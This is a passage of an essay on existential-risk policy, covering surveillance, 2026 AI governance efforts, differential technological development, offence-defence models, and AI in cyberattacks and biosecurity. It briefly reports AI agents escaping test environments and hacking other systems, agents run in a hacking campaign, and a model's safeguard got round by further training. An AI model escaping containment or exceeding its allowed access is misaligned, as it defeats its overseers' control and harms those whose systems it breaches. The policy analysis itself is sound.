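Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, harsh surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to control. A novel is not strong evidence, though, and Bostrom calculates that doubling the apocalyptic residual would add only about as much risk as halving it would remove.

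Nielsen asks whether surveillance could protect people from catastrophe while leaving them at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". It would need very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible and practical elsewhere, that those in charge could detect catastrophic threats but could not misuse what they learned. He notes that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight and seldom divides the work among organisations with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try.

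Some of the techniques already exist in part. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a company that makes DNA to order could check for dangerous sequences without seeing the customer's design. A zero-knowledge proof could let an inspector confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. These methods suit narrow questions with clear answers. It is much harder to specify in advance what preparing a catastrophe looks like in ordinary life. Nielsen wrote in 2026 that a general system of this kind is not possible "with current understanding".

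### What governments attempted in 2026

Some AI companies have paused or limited their own work, but only governments can impose rules on everyone in a territory. Government measures in 2026 addressed policing and global governance but not people's motives, and were on a far smaller scale than Bostrom describes.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would strengthen global governance, mainly by helping states see what others are doing. Principles alone would not restrain a state that expected to gain by ignoring them. They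 could still matter later, because Rabitz finds that stricter rules tend to codify earlier, softer ones without changing much of their substance.

In a race, agreement between the United States and China would matter most. In September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

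These talks also concern global governance in the area where the first-strike problem arises. An incident channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular contact might reduce enmity, which would help in both race models. But neither side can check an unwritten promise. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a firmer bargain, in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to such a pact out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer.

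Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research.

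Of the three efforts, the EU's comes closest to preventive policing, but it monitors a small number of firms rather than the whole population. That could work while only a few companies can build the most dangerous models. It does much less about someone who has already downloaded a capable open model, as the attackers Britain's NCSC described in 2026 had done. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not change the incentives for a first strike.

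## The principle of differential technological development

Differential technological development tries to influence the order in which technologies arrive, whereas police and inspectors can deal only with technologies that already exist. The idea is much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a version of it in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught threatened cities how to withstand attack, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

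### How Bostrom's wording changed

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), as outlined in Betz's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), he replaced "implementation" with "development" and singled out technologies that raise existential risk as the ones to slow most. Among beneficial technologies, he gave priority to those that reduce existential risks, whether from nature or from other technologies, so a system for deflecting asteroids ranked equally with a vaccine against an engineered virus.

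In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) kept the 2014 wording but also applied it to technologies that could devastate civilisation without permanently ending its prospects.

The change from implementation to development matters because a protective technology does nothing until people use it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. Sandberg reports that resentment in the armed forces delayed the locks for years after they became mandatory, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The locks gave poor protection even though their development was complete. For dangerous technologies, development is the better stage at which to intervene, because once many people know how to make something, it is hard to keep them from using it. The most sensible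 reading of the principle combines the two wordings and favors delaying the development of dangerous technologies while hurrying protective ones all the way into use.

Giving priority to existential risk helps in judging a technology that does some ordinary harm but makes extinction less likely, although people still dispute which technologies are protective. Bostrom thinks some cases are fairly obvious. He would have researchers avoid laser isotope separation, which could let a country enrich uranium with less energy in a smaller plant. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making nuclear bombs easier to build. He would speed up work on tools for detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

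The principle would still make sense if people were certain to build every possible technology, since they could influence the order. If a defence cannot arrive before the threat, people can shorten the gap and rely on other measures, or luck, until it does. Bostrom adds that civilisation may be getting better at handling dangerous inventions, which would be a reason to delay them even when no particular defence is on the way. He thinks even one scientist's decision to hold back might help, because delaying a discovery by a month could matter if the technology is dangerous every month until defences are in place.

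### The window of vulnerability

A simple example shows how much the timing can matter. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and people deploy an adequate defence in year 16. In each of the six years between, there is a 3% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all six is 0.97⁶, or 83.3%, so the total risk is 16.7%. For a window of w years with a yearly risk of r, the formula is:

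total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^w

| Change | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Window | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 years | 16.7% |
| Defence comes four years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years | 5.9% |
| Threat comes four years later | Year 14 | Year 16 | 2 years | 5.9% |
| Both come four years sooner | Year 6 | Year 12 | 6 years | 16.7% |
| Both take half as long | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years | 8.7% |

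Speeding up the defence and delaying the threat are equally useful here. Moving both by the same number of years achieves nothing, because the window stays the same length. Doubling the speed of all research shortens the window from six years to three, which helps because people spend less time in danger, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. But it helps less than moving the defence alone, and it could easily backfire. If the faster pace raised the yearly risk from 3% to just under 6%, the three-year window would be as dangerous as the original six-year one.

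According to *Safety regulators*, a LessWrong essay, some writers have stated the principle in terms of the ratio between rates of progress, and others in terms of the ratio between amounts of remaining work or the order of arrival. In the last row, where all research doubles in speed, both ratios and the order stay the same, yet the risk falls by almost half. The length of the window and the danger in each year of it are better guides to the risk.

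On these figures, shortening the six-year window by Bostrom's single month lowers the total risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, that saves about 2.5 million lives in expectation.

Delaying the threat helps only if work on the defence continues. If a four-year halt stopped work on both, both would arrive four years later and the risk would stay at 16.7%. If work on the defence continued at half speed, the defence would arrive two years late and the risk would be 11.5%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a similar result from a model of pausing AI development, in which the value of each month of pause depends on the share of effort that goes to safety during it.

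The example also assumes that nothing protects people during the window and that the defence then works perfectly. Neither is likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover new AI behaviour, even if new capabilities arrive faster than people can respond. However, *Technology Speed Limits* allows for harms that become harder to mitigate as a technology spreads, so a threat that spread quickly in its first years would delay the defence.

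An imperfect defence leaves some risk. If it reduced the yearly risk to 0.1%, the risk over the following century would still be 9.5%. If no defence ever came, a yearly risk of 3% would compound to 78% over 50 years, and delaying the threat would only postpone that risk. This is why Bostrom does not rely on the principle alone.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg turned Bostrom's principle into something closer to a tool for research funders and regulators. Their 2022 preprint, *Differential technology development*, describes the approach as just one way of generating policy options, which people should then judge more broadly. The version published in 2024, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, gives the approach a new name and recommends using the ways technologies affect one another to reduce specific risks.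 Their approach gives existential risk no special place, so a government can apply it to climate change without first accepting Bostrom's views about the far future.

Their forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* defines three types of protective technology:

- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology. Carbon capture, for example, removes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust.
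- **Defensive technologies** leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it can do. A vaccine can protect people from an engineered virus without changing the virus.
- **Substitute technologies** provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal-fired power station.

Each type of technology has its own weakness. A safety technology works only if the owner of the risky technology installs it, and a terrorist will not. A defence works only if it reaches the people in danger. A substitute reduces risk only if people then use less of the technology it is meant to replace.

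Sandberg's clearest example of the principle is a defence against quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. The American standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, before any publicly known quantum computer could carry out Shor's attack. The defence may still be too late for secrets that must last for decades, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists.

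### When people can steer technology

Sandbrink and colleagues say that steering technological development requires the ability to foresee or recognise what a technology will do and to change how soon it arrives. They conclude that people can sometimes do both.

People often fail to foresee what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that hardly reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers later drew on it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg uses both stories but thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from the technology's defining feature. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could tell long before 1945 that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than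 a conventional one. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can watch what the early versions do.

Slowing a technology is easiest when it needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can make and enforce the decision. American export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. According to a passage from the preprint quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a post on the Summer of Protocols forum, delay may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead the field.

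Speeding up a protective technology requires less agreement than holding back a dangerous one. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps when the action is a good one. If ten funders each independently have a 20% chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is again 89%. Researchers also resist new funding less than they resist bans.

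However, money cannot speed up every technology. Sandberg expects funding to work best when engineers can improve an existing technology, the technology acts directly on the danger, and people agree on how to tell whether it works. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but he considers them poor models because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

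### The safety loop

Companies supply much protection without any policy, because customers avoid products that hurt them. Nielsen calls this feedback the safety loop. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had three crashes in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to make much safer jets. The loop worked because passengers bore the risk themselves, nobody could overlook the crashes, and airlines could buy from other manufacturers.

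The market had help from government in doing this. After two more Comets broke up in the air in 1954, British government engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly changed the pressure inside until the metal cracked. They found that metal fatigue had caused the break-ups, which helped every manufacturer, including de Havilland's rivals.

Galasso and Luo, in *Risk perception tort liability and emerging technologies*, found a similar response among makers of medical scanners. After widely reported accidents in which scanners gave patients too much radiation, the companies' patent applications shifted towards radiation safety and away from qualities such as sharper images. According to a VoxEU column about the same research, the whole industry responded, including firms that had no part in the accidents. This is better evidence than the story of a single aircraft, because it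 compares work on safety with work on other features of the same machines. But in both cases the companies acted only after people had been harmed, so we can't rely on this kind of response when the first accident could leave nobody able to respond.

The loop also works badly when the harm falls on people other than the buyer, spreads thinly over a large population, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. Refrigerators show it both succeeding and failing. Early models used ammonia, which is poisonous when it leaks. Manufacturers made kitchens safer by replacing it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which BRINK News describes as cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. But CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere, where they damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. No owner could have noticed this damage, and each refrigerator contributed almost nothing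 to it, so customers had no reason to demand a change.

Nielsen says that people have mostly had to handle such problems through special arrangements outside the market. One option is a tax on the harm, which gives a company a reason to reduce it even if customers don't care. That works for pollution that inspectors can measure, but it is much harder to set the right tax on research that might help someone make a pathogen.

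### Solar power

Carbon dioxide emissions cause diffuse and delayed harm of this sort, and low-emission energy is Sandbrink and colleagues' main precedent for steering technological development. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades solar cells were too expensive for most uses other than satellites. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States and Japan funded solar research. Governments worried more about running out of fuel than about the climate, which became a strong motive only later.

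The decisive policies created demand for solar panels. From 2000, a German law guaranteed anyone who installed them about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply the German market, and China later subsidised solar power at home.

Sandberg gives the usual estimate that the price of panels falls by 20% each time total production doubles. The world had little more than 1 gigawatt of solar capacity in 2000 and more than 1,000 in 2022. That is about ten doublings, which at 20% each would cut the price by 89%, and the actual fall was somewhat larger. After adjusting for inflation, a panel cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. Lower prices also increased sales, so the pattern alone does not prove that subsidies made panels cheap. But the German law created demand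 when solar power could not compete without help, and it is hard to see who else would have bought so many panels.

German consumers paid for this through a surcharge on their electricity bills that reached almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017, while the rest of the world got cheaper panels. In this respect the case supports Sandberg's point that a single willing funder can be enough.

The policy has so far been less successful at reducing harm. Solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen from about 25 billion tonnes in 2000 to more than 37 billion. Emissions would probably be higher without solar power, but governments did much less to hold back fossil fuels than to speed up the substitute, so most of the new supply met growing demand. Substitutes also bring problems of their own, and *The low‐carbon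 risk society* illustrates twelve such trade-offs for solar energy alone. Solar power is therefore strong evidence that governments can speed up a chosen technology, but weaker evidence that this is enough to reduce harm.

### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Governments both held back CFCs, a harmful technology, and helped their replacement. American chemists introduced them around 1930. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1978 the United States banned them from most aerosol cans. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments tightened the treaty to require industrial countries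 to end almost all consumption by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty bans. In 2023 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The prospect of restrictions helped speed up the development of substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its research on alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 the company supported international limits and resumed the research, and it stood to profit from selling the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1991 a fund covered poorer countries' switching costs. These measures gave producers and governments selfish reasons to cooperate, which solar policy mostly did not do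 for coal companies.

Compliance was imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The episode may have slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, which fits Bostrom's 2002 remark that an imperfect ban can be enough for chemicals like these. Hydrofluorocarbons, used as substitutes, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them as well.

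The success was partly luck. CFCs had been in use for more than forty years before anyone warned about them, and the industrial countries' deadline for phasing them out came 22 years after that, but the damage to the ozone layer built up slowly enough for people to stop it. CFCs are also potent greenhouse gases, and Bostrom imagines a world in which industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was severe but delayed. In that world, the same discoveries on the same dates might have come too late to prevent the harm.

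### How far AI resembles these cases

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, just as a few companies made CFCs, so governments can deal with the leading developers. But unlike with CFCs, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can download and copy it. Controlling published models is therefore more like the American attempt to restrict encryption, while controlling the chips and data centres needed to train new ones is more like controlling large chemical plants.

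AI has no safer substitute equivalent to hydrofluorocarbons or solar panels. Electricity is the same whether it comes from coal or sunlight, so a customer loses little by switching. People want general-purpose AI because it can do so many things, and much of the danger comes from that same breadth. A narrow system, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, can replace a general one only for some tasks. Sandberg expects steering to work less well for general-purpose technologies because their effects are mixed and hard to predict. He still thinks the principle clearly applies within AI, where it means developing reliable ways to make powerful systems safe before those systems arrive. AI may have to rely on such safety technologies much more than the energy and chemical industries did.

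Success is also harder to measure with AI. Scientists could measure the ozone over Antarctica, and buyers could compare the prices of solar panels, but no single measurement shows how close AI is to causing a catastrophe. Governments would therefore find it harder to agree on when to tighten a treaty, and companies could more easily dispute the need.

Time may be the largest difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, treats it as possible that very powerful systems are only a short time away. It therefore favours safety measures that developers could put in place quickly, even if imperfect, over methods with stronger guarantees that might not be ready. The plan also considers it plausible that AI will automate research and so speed up its own development. The same automation could speed up safety work, and the plan expects that AI may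 have to take on more of that work. This could resemble the row of the worked example in which both dates halve, with a shorter window and perhaps a higher risk in each year of it.

People also cannot count on being able to tolerate failures. Some illegal CFC production delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not prevent it. If AI helped people to make weapons of mass destruction, a single successful attempt could be a disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is therefore pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, since the defences would have to work in every important domain. This is a good reason not to depend on defences alone, but protecting any one of those domains would still reduce the total risk.

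Rivalry between states also makes delay harder. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, so a government that stopped using them had little to fear from one that did not. AI may well give such an advantage, and Stafford and colleagues show how hostility can lead a state to use a risky technology before learning to make it safe.

The conditions that helped with ozone are easier to find in particular dangers than in AI as a whole. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from an AI. Screening acts directly on the danger, and engineers can improve existing methods. Sandberg thinks they will need to, because comparing orders with a list of known pathogens could miss a new one. The benefit of screening may also be short-lived, since benchtop machines are beginning to let laboratories make DNA without ordering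 it.

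## Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

Screening DNA orders is easy to classify as protective because it keeps dangerous sequences from buyers and gives nobody a new weapon. Many technologies are harder to classify. Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is defined well enough to be a useful category, at least for new technologies whose effects will unfold over decades. Some existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, plainly reduce risk. But when he discusses other cases with well-informed people, they often say the answer is obvious and then disagree about what it is. Funders increasingly pay for work because they consider it protective, so misclassifying a technology could create new dangers.

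Opinions also change. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance, and even superintelligence, among the technologies most worth promoting because they could reduce many other risks, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

### Five ambiguous cases

A second-strike capability is a nuclear force that could survive an attack and retaliate. It can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter a first attack. Nielsen thinks whether it counts as protective or dangerous may depend on the owner's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, and how easily it could use the same weapons for a first strike. That ease depends partly on the weapons' accuracy. Early submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy missiles in hardened silos, so they were useful mainly for retaliating against cities. Later ones are accurate enough for either purpose, so a rival has to guess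 what the owner intends.

The rival's response matters most with a missile shield, such as Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" programme. Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads and the shield can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against an all-out attack, since 900 warheads get through. But if the shield's owner struck first and destroyed 900 warheads on the ground, the shield could stop the remaining 100. The rival can do this calculation too, and might build more missiles or launch early in a crisis.

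Brain-computer interfaces connect a brain directly to a machine. Some people call them protective because they could improve human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future AI systems. Nielsen points out that companies or governments could also use them to influence or dominate people. A device that only reads signals, for example to let a paralysed person move a cursor, gives them less scope to do this than one that also stimulates the brain. If a device does both, whether it is protective or dangerous depends mostly on who controls its software.

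Vaccines come closest to being protective whoever owns them. Nielsen thinks they are clearly protective on balance, but a government could withhold a vaccine from people it wanted to harm, or immunise its own side and then release the disease. Invaders who supposedly infected native peoples with smallpox had a similar advantage, because many of the invaders were already immune. These uses of a vaccine work only if the owner can keep it to itself, so publishing the recipe and licensing several manufacturers would remove most of the danger.

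Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Nielsen reads Bostrom as calling it obviously offensive, which would surprise people who see it as a defence against climate change. This slightly overstates Bostrom's view, since his warning covers only forms that would let "random individuals" alter the climate on their own. He is objecting to who could use the technology. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the stratosphere, has suggested that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon, which a large share of the world's people depend on for food. India might treat that as an attack, whatever the user intended.

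### The offence-defence balance

Military scholars compare attack and defence more exactly using the offence-defence balance, which is the amount an attacker must spend to succeed divided by the amount a defender must spend to prevent it. If it takes $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio makes a strong assumption. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and often it isn't. They therefore start from a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for every pair of investments:

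E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of success, such as territory captured. The balance can now change as both investments grow.

Their main software example concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them until none are left, and the two sides search independently. The attacker finds A flaws, and the chance that the defender has missed any one of them is (N − D)/N. While neither side has found everything:

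expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives the following results.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed each one | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender doesn't know about most of what the attacker finds. When both put in a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws. To find one zero-day on average, an attacker needs 1.1 units of effort if the defender puts in 1, but only 2 if the defender puts in 5. The attacker needs 10 if the defender puts in 9, and no amount is enough if the defender puts in more than that.

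Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose an army can cross a border at ten points, each point has room for one unit of troops from each side, and attackers need twice the defenders' numbers to break through. With one unit on each side, the defender spreads its unit over all ten points while the attacker concentrates at one, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With three units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and nobody gets through.

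The pattern holds only if the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if too many were in the air. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, then on average two out of ten missiles get past ten interceptors and twenty out of a hundred get past a hundred, so equal growth in missiles and interceptors keeps helping the attacker.

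In the model, AI tools that find flaws have the same effect as extra effort on both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automation to help attackers at first, other things being equal, and defenders later. They added that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. In the extreme case where equal effort always finds the same flaws, the attacker never gets a zero-day.

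The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the case where new flaws keep arriving, and the defender must find each one and then queue it for repair. Meanwhile, attackers gather around the flaw and attract more attackers. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the rate at which defenders find flaws and their spare repair capacity (the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive) both exceed the attackers' growth rate.

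Equal improvements to attack and defense can break these conditions. Suppose each attacker attracts others at a rate of 3 a week and leaves at a rate of 2, so the growth rate is 1. Defenders find flaws at a rate of 1.5 and repair them at a rate of 3, while new flaws arrive at a rate of 1. Both conditions hold, because the finding rate exceeds the attackers' growth rate and the repair rate exceeds the arrival rate. If AI doubles the attraction, finding and repair rates, spare repair capacity rises from 2 to 5, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 4, which is more than the new finding rate of 3. The few flaws that go unnoticed for a long time then attract so many attacks that the average number of attacks per flaw has no upper limit.

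This result holds only if attackers' interest keeps reinforcing itself. In a second version of the model, interest fades with time and the average stays finite. In both versions, defenders with a fixed total capacity do best when they find flaws at a rate equal to their spare repair capacity, so a tool that only finds flaws may be a poor investment for a team with a long repair queue.

### The case against a single balance

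A 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct criticises how people debating AI and biosecurity often describe a whole field as "offense-dominant" and hope that enough defensive technology will reverse this. It calls this attitude a "cult of the defensive" and argues that there is no single offense-defense balance for technology to shift.

Two rival countries have two offence-defence balances, because either could attack the other. Suppose it costs country A three times as much to attack country B as it costs B to defend itself, a ratio of 3:1. B can attack A for one sixth of what A must spend on defence, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, so both countries have a comparative advantage in attack. If A builds walls that raise the second ratio to 1:1, the product becomes 3:1 and both countries have a comparative advantage in defence.

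But the walls could make another conflict worse. A third country might have a contagious biological weapon that it has never used, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. If the walls also keep infected people from leaving A, the third country has less to fear from using the weapon there. The example is contrived, but the government in Nielsen's example, which vaccinates its own side before releasing a disease, gains in the same way.

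The best reply is that careful users of the concept already accept much of this criticism. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, and note that it is sometimes more appropriate to speak of "an" offence-defence balance than "the" balance. The criticism therefore counts against calling all of biology or all of cybersecurity offence-dominant, but not against comparing the costs of attack and defence in a specific conflict. It is also weaker when it is clear which side is the attacker. A city does not threaten anyone else by preparing for a lone bioterrorist, and the essay concedes that some defensive work against such dangers is very promising.

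The balance between cyber offence and defence has many meanings, and Andrew Lohn argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that asking which side it favours matters less than pushing it towards defence. A software company can reasonably buy a better tool for finding its own flaws without knowing whether attackers or defenders have the advantage worldwide.

This does not address the critic's point about states that might strike first. Better defences can leave both sides less safe, as with the missile shield, and diplomacy may do more good.

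### Cybersecurity in 2025 and 2026

Software security offers the best evidence for testing the model, because both attackers and defenders now use AI to find flaws. Defenders' use became visible first. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also reported that by early November, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. The NCSC reported its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks later that month.

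The attackers' red-teaming software was hard to classify as protective or dangerous, because it also makes a company safer when a hired tester runs it. Martin identifies Artex as the tool the NCSC considered predominant and says it was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. Such tools search exhaustively but noisily, so defenders can detect them easily, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

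The NCSC found that good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks, which shows a gap in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but the software maker still has to write a patch and every user has to install it. Until then, attackers can exploit the known flaw without needing a zero-day.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, study the organisations most exposed to this problem. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security in the previous year. They argue that many such firms have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. AI makes each attack cheaper, so more of these firms become worth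 attacking.

In the ten-flaw example, this is like a defender staying at 2 units of effort while the attacker goes from 2 to 8, which raises expected zero-days from 1.6 to 6.4. Defenders benefit from the later part of the curve only if they keep investing, and Murphy and Stone expect many firms to do so only after suffering serious damage.

Even the better-prepared firms may install updates too slowly. Cosandal and colleagues describe a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a brand of print-management software. The agents broke into their first real system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. A firm that met a two-week deadline for updates could still have been compromised.

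Defenders also find it harder to hand over work to AI. Martin reports an explanation from David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's program acts on systems that people are using, often without a clear sign of success. A bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to review each action.

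Some evidence points the other way, including Mosk's finding that the firms in Project Glasswing kept up with their repairs. Aspen Digital, a US technology policy programme, suggests from its own measurements that defenders may be gaining momentum, especially in software security. Automated hacking tools raised similar fears in the 2000s, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, but defenders adopted them for their own testing. The commentary predicts that defenders will do the same with AI after a period in which some organisations are exposed.

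In its annual report, as Martin describes it, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can monitor and change them, but it says this advantage "is not a given". Chismon's warning is compatible with this view because it was mainly about the near future. Together, they resemble the model's pattern, in which attackers gain early and defenders gain later.

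None of this confirms the pattern, because nobody knows how many flaws remain, or therefore how close defenders are to finding most of them. Measuring how often independent searches find the same flaws would help estimate the total. If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and have 10 in common, the program probably has about 1,000 in total. If they have 80 in common, it probably has about 125. Teams that use similar AI tools would overlap more for that reason alone, so the estimate would be too low. The best study that Garfinkel and Dafoe could cite in 2019 suggested that attackers seldom rediscovered the flaws defenders had found, which implied that defenders were a long way from finding them all.

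The evidence is good enough to judge some uses. A flaw-finding tool probably protects a software maker that can fix the flaws and send updates automatically, but it may harm an organisation without a repair process. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the agency's guidance that finding flaws can make security worse if nobody is ready to manage and fix them.

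### Biology

Biology offers much less evidence about outcomes, because nobody can watch attacks rise and fall from month to month, but researchers can measure capability. Bengio and colleagues cite the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The test asked difficult practical questions, many of them with images. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, which is now well out of date, scored about 44%.

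The same advice from an AI model could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. It could make a larger difference to a would-be terrorist with little training, who may have no experts to consult, than to a vaccine laboratory that already employs them. Producing a virus still takes much more than getting answers to questions, and Bengio and colleagues stress the uncertainty. They report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

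Specialised tools are spreading as well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The analysts examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A safeguard may also fail after release. The developers of one model had kept certain harmful data out of its training, but other researchers got round this by training it further on 110 viruses that infect humans.

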